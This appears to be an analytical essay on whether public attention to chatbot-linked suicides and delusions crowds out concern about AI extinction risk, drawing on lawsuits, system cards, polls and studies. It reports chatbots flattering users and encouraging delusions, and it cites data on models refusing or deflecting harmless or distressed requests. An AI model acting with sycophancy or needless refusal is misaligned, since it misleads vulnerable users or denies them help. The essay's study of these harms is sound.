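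The online essay *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* compares AI to an asteroid and criticises people who believe in the danger but keep commenting publicly on housing policy, geopolitics and campus culture. A reader could extend the same criticism to public comment on suicides linked to chatbots, but those cases are about AI, and campaigners such as Tegmark see them as a source of allies.

People who study campaigning mostly lean against this view. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) concluded that messages about extinction had not mobilised the public for long, and favoured talking about concrete harms. Even Yudkowsky and Soares, who might be expected to see the delusion cases as a distraction, use them as evidence in their supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*. Some people may hold the view privately, since few would want to publish a complaint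 that teenagers' deaths get too much attention, but that is only a guess.

The argument works only if both kinds of safety work draw on the same people and money. Often they don't, since a company can hire clinicians and still pay for its tests of dangerous capabilities. They are most likely to compete for the time of the people who train and evaluate every model, and of the managers who decide what has to be finished before a release.

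Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 devotes about four of its 200-odd pages to mental health and more than 90 to catastrophic-risk evaluations, cybersecurity and alignment. Page counts are a poor guide to staff time, and the families have mostly sued other companies, so the balance at OpenAI could be different. Still, the card gives little sign that mental health has displaced the other work.

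Some of the work may also serve both purposes. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about signs of danger in a user's earlier conversations, which ChatGPT can consult for a limited time. OpenAI wrote that it might explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity. This is reasonable, because someone trying to make a weapon could spread the questions over several chats, but it would not stop agents that misbehave inside OpenAI's own tests.

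### The rights of many users

The overreaction argument has many more defenders, including Clay Calvert of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington. In *Free Speech Tradeoffs and Roleplaying Chatbots*, Calvert (2025) discussed a suit in which two minors and their mothers asked a federal court to take Character.AI offline until its maker fixed the alleged defects. More than 20 million people used the app each month, and Calvert argued that such an order would sacrifice their right to lawful speech to protect a few.

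In the same article, he praised Character.AI for building separate models for teenagers and adults, but regretted that it did so only after Sewell Setzer's death. He thought the company should have assessed the risks before release. His trade-off is therefore a strong objection to shutting a service down, but a much weaker one to making it safer for children.

Calvert pointed out in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* (2026) that the Character.AI settlements left the disputes over product liability, causation and free speech unresolved. He thinks the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output, and in AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) he criticised Judge Conway for doubting it. If higher courts agree, he expects most injury claims to fail unless the plaintiff can meet the Supreme Court's demanding test for incitement to violence. Until those courts rule, companies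 have to guess what they must restrict, and a nervous legal department will probably restrict more than the law turns out to require.

*Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026), by TechFreedom, a think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation of technology, urges AI firms to take the deaths "extremely seriously" but warns judges against bending free-speech law to reach a sympathetic result. It also refers to a "panic over AI outputs". Freethink's *A tragedy, a lawsuit, and the birth of an AI moral panic* likens the reaction to Garcia's case to earlier scares about technology. FIRE, a free-speech group, recalls the alarm over Orson Welles's radio drama about a Martian invasion and the dire predictions that never came true.

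These comparisons are to alarms that proved false, but the alarm about cigarettes was justified. Chatbots also differ from a radio play, which is the same for every listener, because they may answer one person for months. People can overreact even to a serious danger, so the drawbacks of caution do not show that the harm is small.

### What users say they have lost

In October 2025, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" because of mental health concerns, which made it "less useful/enjoyable to many users who had no mental health problems", according to Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025). He said OpenAI had now mitigated the serious problems and could relax most of the restrictions. He had an obvious interest in saying so. But the episode also shows that companies have a commercial reason to undo excessive caution, because annoyed customers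 may leave, but legislators have no such reason to revisit a law.

Some of the most annoyed customers were devoted users of GPT-4o, who campaigned under the hashtag #keep4o. In September 2025 OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model in the middle of an emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 of the campaign's posts on X. Of the posts that made a specific demand, 21% opposed this switching or other changes to the model's behaviour, and 13% complained about stigma, including descriptions of GPT-4o's users as addicted or delusional.

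The posts are good evidence that people felt a loss, but not that GPT-4o was good for them. They came from 6,270 accounts that had chosen to join a protest, and Wu has checked only part of the automated coding. GPT-4o was also one of the models that did badly in tests with delusional users.

For *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 53 people, then interviewed six users and ten mental health professionals about refusals. One user felt "infantilized" when he remarked that alcohol tired him more as he got older and the chatbot replied that it could not give medical advice and that he should speak to a doctor. Another was thinking about a prayer ritual when the chatbot said it could not break curses. A woman who manages a disability said that without ChatGPT she would be "more alone and more sad".

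The professionals rated refusals somewhat higher than the users did, averaging 4.07 against 3.64 on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. The examples came from news stories and Reddit, where people mostly report bad experiences, so both scores may be too low. Participants rated the long-term effects of refusals as better than the immediate ones. One man was angry and sad when ChatGPT told him to seek help, but later decided that it "did the right thing".

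### How often chatbots refuse

Interviews can't show how common such refusals are. In December 2025 Anthropic reported that its latest models refused at most 0.075% of harmless requests on topics such as suicide prevention research. The test used single artificial messages and put ambiguous ones in a separate category, so the rate in real conversations may be higher.

A chatbot can also be overcautious without refusing. Anthropic gave its models old conversations in which an earlier Claude might have been too agreeable, and asked them to continue. Haiku 4.5 corrected course in 37% of these and Opus 4.5 in only 10%. Anthropic had trained Haiku to push back more, but found that this could feel excessive to users.

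Some other developers' models refuse much more often. *Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on more than 3,000 social media posts about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and counted a reply as a failure to engage if it offered only a referral or a disclaimer. Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, failed to engage with 21% to 28% of the posts, depending on the set of posts. The rate was 9.5% to 19% for Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model, and close to zero for most of the others.

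Caution should protect the people who write such posts, so these refusals are safety failures too. When Goel and colleagues told the models that a post expressed suicidal thoughts, the models engaged more, but their replies did not reliably become safer. The same happened when the researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with refusal in the two models that refused most. Instructions developed with clinicians reduced both refusals and risky replies, as scored by another AI model. At least for some models, then, a company can reduce refusals and make the chatbot safer at the same time.

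### Why most alarms would be false

Rare conditions cause trouble for any detector. Suppose a company wants to find users with signs of psychosis or mania, and that 7 in 10,000 weekly users have them, which is OpenAI's own estimate. Suppose also that its detector is 99% accurate in both directions, so that it catches 99% of affected users and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. For every million users, one week's check would give these results:

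| | Affected users | Everyone else |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of people | 700 | 999,300 |
| Number flagged | 693 | 9,993 |

The detector flags 10,686 people, and 9,993 of those flags, or about 94%, are false alarms. For at least half of the alarms to be right, it could wrongly flag no more than about 0.07% of unaffected users. Calvert quotes OpenAI's warning that these conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can greatly change its figures. But even if the true rate were twice as high, 88% of the alarms would be false.

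If false alarms were spread randomly across users each week, about 41% of unaffected users would get at least one in a year. In practice, the same people, such as novelists and users with unusual religious beliefs, would probably get them repeatedly.

How much false alarms matter depends on the response to them. Anthropic uses a small model to scan active chats for signs of suicidal thoughts, including in fiction, and responds with a banner listing sources of help. Showing the banner to fourteen people who don't need it does little harm compared with the good of reaching one who does. Locking fourteen accounts, or sending the police to fourteen homes, would do serious harm. The company could make the detector less sensitive, but it would then miss more affected users than the seven per million it already misses.

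Safeguards against catastrophic misuse also cause false alarms. In Anthropic's early data on Claude Fable 5, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, more than 95% of sessions never switched to a less capable model. The rest, which could be nearly one in twenty, triggered a safeguard, and some of those users were presumably doing nothing wrong. Anthropic acknowledged that the cybersecurity filters on Fable 5.1 would still block some harmless uses "out of an abundance of caution". Anyone who objects to false alarms in principle must therefore object to some of the controls that the catastrophic-risk community most wants.

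### Private chats and proof of age

A detector has to read conversations that users may think of as private. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without its safety summaries. This suggests that the summaries don't make those replies worse, but it doesn't show that users are happy for OpenAI to keep them.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil-liberties group, worries more about what Congress might require. EFF's *Concerns with the SCREEN Act, KOSA, the Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026), a letter to the leaders of the Senate Commerce Committee, also criticises the CHATBOT Act, which would make AI companies offer parents an account with a "full record of the conversations and activity" of their teenage children. Parents of teenagers could decline the account, but the company would have to build the system anyway, and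 EFF expects the archives to attract hackers and litigants. Such a record might alert some parents to a crisis, but it might also lead a teenager to confide in a less careful app or in nobody.

Rules for teenagers affect adults too, because a company cannot tell who is a teenager without checking everyone. EFF objects that adults would have to hand over identity documents, face scans or bank records, and that several age-verification companies have already been breached. Calvert raised the same concern about a Texas law requiring age checks for online pornography. The Supreme Court upheld that law in June 2025, so a burden on adults' privacy does not necessarily make age checks unconstitutional. Altman's plan to "treat adult users like adults" also relied on verification, at least for erotica.

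EFF opposes the GUARD Act, which would restrict minors' use of AI companions, for similar reasons. The revised bill raises the maximum fine from $100,000 to $250,000 per violation but leaves important definitions unclear. EFF expects some small developers to respond by blocking all young people, including isolated teenagers who might use a chatbot to practise talking to others. But EFF accepts that the concerns behind the bill are real, and it credits the sponsors with narrowing an earlier version that could have covered nearly every chatbot, which suggests that legislators can correct some overreactions before a bill becomes law.

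Leicht is as sceptical of age checks as EFF is. He writes that age limits "exist everywhere and really work nowhere", and points out that British downloads of VPNs, which can hide a user's location, surged after the Online Safety Act took effect. If he is right, Congress could spend its limited time on a law that makes adults give up privacy without keeping children off the chatbots.

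## Whether concern about one harm reduces concern about the other

People may not have a fixed amount of worry to divide among AI harms. Someone who reads about Adam Raine's death might decide that extinction is a far-fetched distraction from real dangers, or might start to distrust AI in general and take extinction more seriously. Congress has limited time, and newsrooms and laboratories also work within fixed limits, so one harm could crowd out the other in these institutions even if that never happens in a reader's mind.

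### What extinction headlines do to readers

The best experiments on individuals test the older complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third.

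One group of participants read five headlines, with a few lines of text, about AI as a threat to human existence. Another group read about AI's immediate risks, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the New York Times. Depending on the study, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The outcomes included present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses.

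The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the average ratings. An asterisk marks results that stayed statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests.

| Rating | First study | Second study | Third study |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
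| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses. With that many tests, three or four would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

The fall of 0.42 is the only sign of distraction in the table. It narrowly missed statistical significance after the correction, and it did not recur in the third study, which had more participants and had each of them rate every statement. A rough calculation from the published p-value gives a range of about −0.2 to +0.4 for the true effect in the third study, so a fall as large as 0.42 looks unlikely. Participants also still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones after reading about extinction.

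Hoes described the findings cautiously in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of" alertness to present problems. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay on LessWrong, goes further and states, based on the experiments, that the distraction claim is untrue.

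That claim is too strong, because a participant can rate every danger 9 out of 10, whereas a voter with one vote or a donor with one cheque has to choose. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants to rank risks and to sign a petition, which is closer to a real choice, but their published test of whether concern about one harm distracts from the other relies on the ratings. They also measured reactions to a handful of headlines, not to months of news.

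### The reverse experiment

For the chatbot cases, the important question is whether stories about suicides and delusions make people less concerned about extinction. No published experiment appears to have tested this directly.

Hoes and Gilardi came close to answering this question, since one of their groups read only about immediate risks. They chart how that group rated existential risk but don't report an estimate of the effect. Their data are public, so another researcher could calculate it. That estimate would still be about stories of bias and misinformation. They finished their fieldwork four months before Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies.

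The effect may not be the same in both directions. Extinction is abstract and nobody has experienced it, so opinions about it may be easier to shift. A story about a teenager's death could raise concern about extinction by making AI seem more dangerous, or lower it by making distant dangers seem less real.

The nearest substitute is a project led by Tabi Ward, described in *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Ward's team gave each of 1,794 people in the US, Britain and Australia a short story on a subject such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots or AI-designed chemical weapons. Some versions followed a single victim and others gave statistics. Concern about AI risks rose after every story, and rose more when the story had an identifiable victim.

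This is slight evidence against crowding out, because a story about one harm raised a general measure of concern. But the published summary doesn't separate extinction from other risks, so concern about extinction could have fallen even as overall concern rose. The most compelling story was about an imaginary victim of an AI-designed nerve agent, so a story about one person can evidently convey a catastrophic risk too, at least in fiction.

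### Polls and searches

The public may treat the two concerns differently when it has to choose between them. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested which messages about AI would best persuade 1,063 Americans to take action, such as signing a petition. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four of the 18 messages and picked the most and least compelling. Among the six themes, messages about jobs ranked first, messages about children also did well, and messages about existential risk ranked last.

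Focus group participants repeatedly brought up the cases of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine. Yet the mental health theme did poorly, largely because of one message about an AI therapist that made its user "doubt what's even real anymore". The cases may move people mainly because some of the victims were children. If so, stories about deluded adults would have much less political effect.

The test shows which messages persuade people, but it does not show whether hearing one message makes another less persuasive. Its designers also have a stake in the result. Trippenbach works for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI risk and wants to know what will mobilise the public.

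The same team found that internet searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the 2023 pause letter and the extinction statement, then rose in late August 2025, when the press was covering suicides linked to chatbots. Searches for "AI extinction" had been extremely low all along, so the suicide stories can't have drawn many searchers away from that topic. It is also unclear from the searches what kind of regulation people had in mind.

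Polls conflict on whether concern about losing control of AI has fallen. Trippenbach and colleagues describe it as steady at around 60% across several surveys up to mid-2025, but the survey cited in the LessWrong post that argues against opening with extinction found a steep fall. Differences in wording could explain the conflict. Only a series that repeats the same question could show a trend, and most of the lawsuits came too late to explain a fall before the summer of 2025.

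The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) reports a February 2026 survey of 1,004 likely American voters that covered both subjects. In it, 74% agreed that companies should test chatbots before release for harms such as increased suicidal thoughts, and 69% agreed with prohibiting superintelligence until it could be developed safely. If everyone answered both questions, at least 43% must have agreed with both, since the two figures add up to 143%.

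Many Americans, then, see no conflict between the two demands. But agreeing with a pollster is as easy as giving a high rating, and the institute was using the poll to promote its own campaign. A single poll also can't show whether the chatbot cases had changed anyone's mind.

### The surge of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, announced on X that he was leaving. He accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". Two days later, Forlini (2026) reported that the post had more than 150 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly backed him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%, according to *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026).

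Coxon's post drew a surge of attention to extinction nearly two years after Garcia sued, while chatbot suits were multiplying in several courts. This rules out the simplest version of crowding out, in which the suits use up the public's capacity to worry about AI. Extinction might still have received more attention, or received it sooner, without the suits.

*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives 6.1 million views for Jan Leike's earlier post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024, before any of the main chatbot suits. Mrinank Sharma's warning on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 reached only about 1 million views in two days. A San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate twelve suits against OpenAI that same month. Coxon's audience was far larger seven months later, when there were more suits, which makes it harder to attribute Sharma's small audience to attention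 on the lawsuits. View counts also depend on who shares a post and when, and X can count the same person more than once.

Tegmark's strategy would predict that the lawsuits helped Coxon, but Lichtenberg instead points to an audience that already distrusted the industry. Polls had turned against data centres in February and March 2026, and by September 64% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey said it was not a good thing to build them rapidly. Axios similarly traces the public's souring on AI to jobs, power bills and data centres. Neither account of the surge mentions chatbot deaths, though these may still have added to the distrust.

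Lichtenberg also considers an "availability cascade", a term from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. In a cascade, people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, which leads them to repeat it to others. This can happen to a true claim as easily as to a false one, so the size of the surge is weak evidence of how likely extinction is. Likewise, the frequency of the chatbot stories in the news is a poor guide to how often chatbots harm people.

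The surge didn't stop officials from pursuing everyday harms either. Within ten weeks, ten states had sued OpenAI, eight of them partly over sycophancy and delusions. These suits are an imperfect measure of attention, because lawyers had probably started preparing some of them before Coxon resigned.

Counting news articles would be a better test, but it has to separate the number of stories about a harm from their share of AI coverage. Suppose a newspaper runs 100 stories about AI in a month, 20 of them about extinction. A year later it runs 200 in a month, with 60 about suicides linked to chatbots and 30 about extinction. Extinction's share has fallen from 20% to 15%, but the number of extinction stories has risen by half. The suicide stories have displaced extinction stories only if the newspaper would otherwise have run more than 30 about extinction, and they could equally have displaced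 stories about other subjects, such as sport.

### Two research literatures

Researchers can take on fewer new concerns than readers can, and they already work in fairly separate groups. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for terms typical of AI safety or AI ethics. They then used a language model to discard irrelevant papers, which left 6,442. "Safety" includes subjects such as deceptive models and existential risk, and "ethics" includes subjects such as fairness and accountability, so the labels roughly match the catastrophic-risk and present-harm communities.

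Roytburg and Miller then mapped who had written papers with whom. Among researchers with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same category. 16.9% of safety and ethics researchers could reach one another through five or fewer co-authorship links, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled at random. The separation is real, but it looks moderate in the second comparison.

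Roytburg and Miller also argue that the link between the two fields depends on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. But the figure was still 52.9% when the safety and ethics labels were shuffled, so most of this concentration arises because a few prolific authors have many connections, whatever their field. The 58.0% figure is therefore only weak evidence that the link between safety and ethics is unusually fragile.

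They also found that 51% of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers had used terms from both lists. Some may have used only a stray word from the other field, but the overlap suggests that researchers aren't strictly divided into two camps.

Two groups of researchers who never write together may still both be growing, and they can read each other's work, so separation doesn't show that one is crowding out the other. The papers mostly predate the lawsuits, so they are most useful as a baseline. Studies of chatbots and delusions could link the fields because they need people who understand both psychiatry and model training.

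*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who could each choose only three of 24 risks as their greatest concerns for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, but only 26.8% of the experts chose them. "Overreliance and unsafe use", the category closest to the chatbot cases, came eighth, although it ranked only 20th for severity.

Vivid news stories might explain the gap between the experts' top concerns and the severity ratings. Each expert could choose only three concerns, so picking overreliance meant leaving out another risk. But all the experts chose top concerns, while only specialists in a risk rated its severity, so the two rankings reflect different people's opinions. The choices were also so scattered that overreliance can't have taken many picks from any one other risk.

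### What a shared signature means

Outside the conferences, members of the two communities have signed the same documents. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) calls for prohibiting superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it can be safe, and for testing chatbots before release to see whether they increase users' suicidal thoughts. It also opposes "sycophantic validation" that makes people dependent.

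Its signers include Megan Garcia; Allan Brooks, who is suing OpenAI; and Meetali Jain, who directs Tech Justice Law. Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, also signed, as did several staff members at the Center for AI Safety. Another signer is Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's present effects on society.

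Axios reported in March on an open letter for sweeping AI safeguards backed by Steve Bannon, Glenn Beck, Ralph Nader and Susan Rice. All four signed the declaration, so the letter is almost certainly the same document and not a second example of cooperation. Bannon, Beck and Rice also signed a separate statement whose only demand is a prohibition on superintelligence. It has 134,015 signatures, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Artificial Intelligence* page.

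This cooperation began before the lawsuits. In October 2023, a year before Garcia sued, the institute and the youth group Encode Justice published a joint letter on "Addressing Both Present Harms and Emerging Threats". The lawsuits added people who could speak from experience, such as Garcia and Brooks.

Still, people can sign the same document with very different priorities. The declaration doesn't rank its 33 principles, so a parent who cares only about companion apps and a researcher who cares only about superintelligence can both endorse it. The Project Liberty Institute signed but noted that some liability provisions would need more work. Hardin (2026), in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, presented the declaration as a definition of a growing movement, which is a reason to make it broad.

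The signers may not agree for the same reasons. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down arguments about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast. Guests who disagreed about extinction mostly differed over forecasts and over what causes what. Values and definitions mattered much more in disputes about AI and human relationships than in those about extinction. For example, Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the companion app Replika, offered evidence that chatbots reduced loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not contest that evidence, but he doubted that comfort from an artificial partner was the kind of good that mattered.

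These disputes were between optimists and pessimists, not between the two communities, and podcast guests aren't typical. But the disputes suggest how a coalition could split. New evidence about what AI can do might change some members' minds about superintelligence without affecting other members' objection to artificial friends.

Spending money and staff time on an issue is better evidence of a priority than signing a letter. Public Citizen, whose research director Rick Claypool wrote a report on chatbot harms, joined the November 2026 suit to halt further AI development. The Future of Life Institute, whose original focus was catastrophic risk, published policy papers in July 2026 on both child safety and liability for catastrophic harm. Both organisations seem to have added a concern without dropping their original one. They would face a harder choice if Congress offered strong protection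 for children in exchange for blocking state laws on frontier models, as the White House proposed in June. The children's groups' decision to accept or reject such a deal would be better evidence of their priorities than any letter.

### The evidence that would settle it

The missing experiment on individuals would be simple. Researchers could randomly assign people to read about a chatbot suicide, extinction caused by AI, or something unrelated to AI, then ask them to divide 100 points among AI dangers and other public problems. If reading about the suicide led people to shift points from extinction to chatbots, concern about one harm would be crowding out concern about the other. If it led them to shift points from crime or taxes to both AI dangers, concern about one would be increasing concern about the other. Detecting an effect as small as a tenth of a standard deviation would take roughly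 1,600 people in each group, which is affordable. Asking them again a month later would show whether the effect lasted.

Testing this for the press would require weekly counts of stories on both subjects from the same outlets since early 2024, along with the total number of AI stories. The days after the Raine suit and after Coxon's post would be the most useful, because editors did not choose when those events happened. Polls that asked the same questions before and after those dates would show whether readers' concerns shifted with the coverage.

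Repeating Roytburg and Miller's co-authorship analysis with papers from 2026 and 2027 would show whether work on chatbots and delusions had brought the fields closer. It would not show what researchers gave up to do that work. Finding that out would require grant records, to show whether the new money came from existing safety budgets, and job histories, to show what the researchers had been studying before.

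## What AI companies changed, and why

AI companies publish little about their budgets or staffing, but they do announce product changes. The date of each announcement helps narrow down what could have prompted the change, though there is usually more than one possible cause.

| Date | Change | What had already happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 28 April 2025 | OpenAI starts withdrawing a flattering GPT-4o update | Users had complained for days |
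| 7 August 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5, with changes meant to reduce sycophancy | The April episode, Garcia's suit against Character Technologies and news stories about delusions |
| 26 August 2025 | OpenAI describes gaps in its safeguards | The Raines sued that day |
| 3 October 2025 | OpenAI updates ChatGPT's default model to respond better to distress | The Raine suit, but OpenAI was already working on an update when it began |
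| 27 October 2025 | OpenAI adds emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard tests | The same events |
| 29 October 2025 | Character.AI announces its ban on open-ended chats for under-18s | Several family suits, news stories and a federal investigation |
| 13 February 2026 | OpenAI removes GPT-4o from ChatGPT | At least twelve suits, and most users had moved to newer models |
| 18 August 2026 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens | More family suits, and one by Florida |
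| 30 October 2026 | OpenAI announces new limits for teenagers on information about weapons | Nine states had sued OpenAI that month |

OpenAI withdrew the April update before any family had sued the company, so user complaints are the obvious cause of that decision. It is harder to identify what caused the later decisions.

### The weeks around the Raine suit

OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) on the day the Raines sued. The company wrote that it had planned to say more after its next major update, but was speaking sooner because of "recent heartbreaking cases". It named no family, and news stories may have influenced the timing as well as the lawsuit. The New York Times had reported in June on users whose delusions ChatGPT had encouraged.

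Much of the work was already under way. ChatGPT was reminding people to take breaks during very long sessions, and OpenAI was consulting more than 90 physicians. It was also preparing a GPT-5 update that would calm people by "grounding the person in reality", for example when a user who had not slept for two nights believed he was invincible. OpenAI had a strong incentive to look well prepared that day, but it can't have arranged all this in a day.

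A week later, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) set out a plan for the next 120 days. The company promised that within a month parents would be able to link their account to a teenager's, switch off ChatGPT's memory and receive an alert if the system detected acute distress. It also planned to send some sensitive conversations to its slower reasoning models, which followed safety rules more consistently in its tests. OpenAI again said the work had started earlier. The suit probably affected the plan's deadlines more than its contents, since a company can't easily postpone something it has publicly promised within a month.

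The Raines' suit demanded parental controls and a firm stop to conversations about self-harm. OpenAI promised the controls within a week of the suit, but it did not adopt the firm stop as a general rule. It later published a sample reply to a frightened user who believed that aircraft were stealing his thoughts. The reply suggested people he could contact and then continued, "Let's keep talking." On this point OpenAI seems to have followed its own view of good care rather than the complaint.

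### What the October scores measure

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares ChatGPT's default model of 15 August with that of 3 October. The safety score for emotional reliance, which covers unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT, rose from 0.507 to 0.976. The safety score for mental health, which covers users with signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, rose from 0.273 to 0.926.

OpenAI's metric, "not_unsafe", is the share of replies that other language models judge to comply with the company's policy on the subject. By this measure, about 73% of the August model's replies on the mental health test broke the policy, compared with about 7% of the October model's. The score doesn't show how many distressed people ChatGPT helped, because a reply can comply with the policy without helping anyone.

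The August scores were low partly because OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. This choice makes the October model's improvement look larger, and OpenAI warned that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. OpenAI also used the same detailed guides to train the model and to track its performance, so the training prepared the October model for this kind of grading.

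OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives two other measures. The table shows how much undesirable replies fell on each. The figures in the first row are derived from the system-card scores.

| Measure | October model compared with | Mental health | Emotional reliance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Difficult test conversations, graded by language models | GPT-5 of August | 90% | 95% |
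| OpenAI's estimate for real conversations | GPT-5 of August | 65% | About 80% |
| Difficult conversations, rated by clinicians | GPT-4o | 39% | 42% |

The clinicians found a much smaller improvement, even though they compared the October model with the older GPT-4o. That comparison should have shown a larger improvement, because OpenAI had said in August that GPT-5 already gave over 25% fewer poor responses than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. The clinicians rated different conversations and often disagreed with one another, which may explain part of the difference. Their figures are still the safer ones to quote. Independent tests, such as the one by Nicholls and colleagues, also suggest that OpenAI's models improved.

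There is little sign that OpenAI neglected other product-safety problems to achieve this. Scores improved in ten of the addendum's eleven other categories of disallowed content and fell slightly in extremism, from 0.933 to 0.925. The October model did slightly worse on a test of factual questions. The addendum doesn't report tests for dangerous capabilities such as cyberattacks, so it can't show whether work on those capabilities lost staff or computing time.

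OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its baseline tests, which in this area had covered only suicide and self-harm. This change will probably matter for longer than the update itself because it applies to future releases. The August model launched ten months after Garcia sued Character Technologies, and OpenAI acknowledged that the two new evaluations did not exist at launch, so her suit alone had evidently not persuaded OpenAI to make them standard.

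OpenAI revised its rules for how models should behave on the same day it published the scores. Its *Model Spec* (2025) lists protecting the company from "legal and reputational harm" among its goals, alongside preventing serious harm to people. The February 2025 version already included the goal of protecting the company, so the Raine suit did not inspire it. But the goal confirms that OpenAI considers lawsuits when it decides how ChatGPT should behave.

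### Character.AI and the end of GPT-4o

Outside pressure is easier to see at Character.AI. In October 2025 it limited under-18s to two hours of open-ended chat a day, and by 25 November it ended such chats for them altogether. This went much further than its separate model for teenagers, and the company had little commercial reason to turn away some of its keenest users. Character.AI cited news reports and questions from regulators. It did not cite the lawsuits, but because it was a defendant, its lawyers probably would not have wanted it to.

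California law gives companies a particular reason not to mention lawsuits when they explain safety changes. In strict liability cases, the state's courts can let plaintiffs use a later safety change as evidence that the earlier product was defective. A company's stated motives are therefore weak evidence of why it made a change, especially when they leave out the lawsuits.

Users also pushed OpenAI in the opposite direction. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it for paying customers within days because many of them protested. The Raines sued later that month, yet GPT-4o stayed available for more than five months afterward. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire the model, it said only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

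OpenAI may have retired GPT-4o because few people used it, and it withdrew several other models at the same time. But GPT-4o was also the model in many of the lawsuits, and keeping it available exposed OpenAI to more of them. Only internal documents could show how much each reason affected the decision.

### From self-harm to violence

OpenAI then launched ChatGPT for Teens. ABC7 San Francisco's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026) connected the launch with a string of lawsuits over the harm or death of young people. Common Sense Media tested the product and called it an unacceptable risk seven weeks later. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that the group found failures in five key areas.

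OpenAI's next changes were mainly about violence towards other people. The company said it would withhold practical information about weapons from teenagers and publish a Community Safety Report in 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). ChatGPT could also end conversations fixated on violence (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). The Raines had wanted a similar firm stop for conversations about self-harm.

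The 200 referrals are hard to interpret because, as Rijo points out, OpenAI gave no earlier figure for comparison. Even an increase could mean more dangerous users, better detection or a lower threshold for calling the police. OpenAI announced the changes sixteen days after eight states sued it. It probably could not have designed them that quickly, but it could have announced them earlier than planned.

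### Manipulation as a catastrophic risk

A frontier safety framework is a company's written policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model has them. Manipulation is a natural capability to include, because a model that can lead a lonely person into a delusion might also help someone mislead voters.

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, included persuasion as a risk category. The company removed it on 15 April 2025, nine days before it started releasing the flattering GPT-4o update. Its recent models had already reached "medium" risk in that category, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

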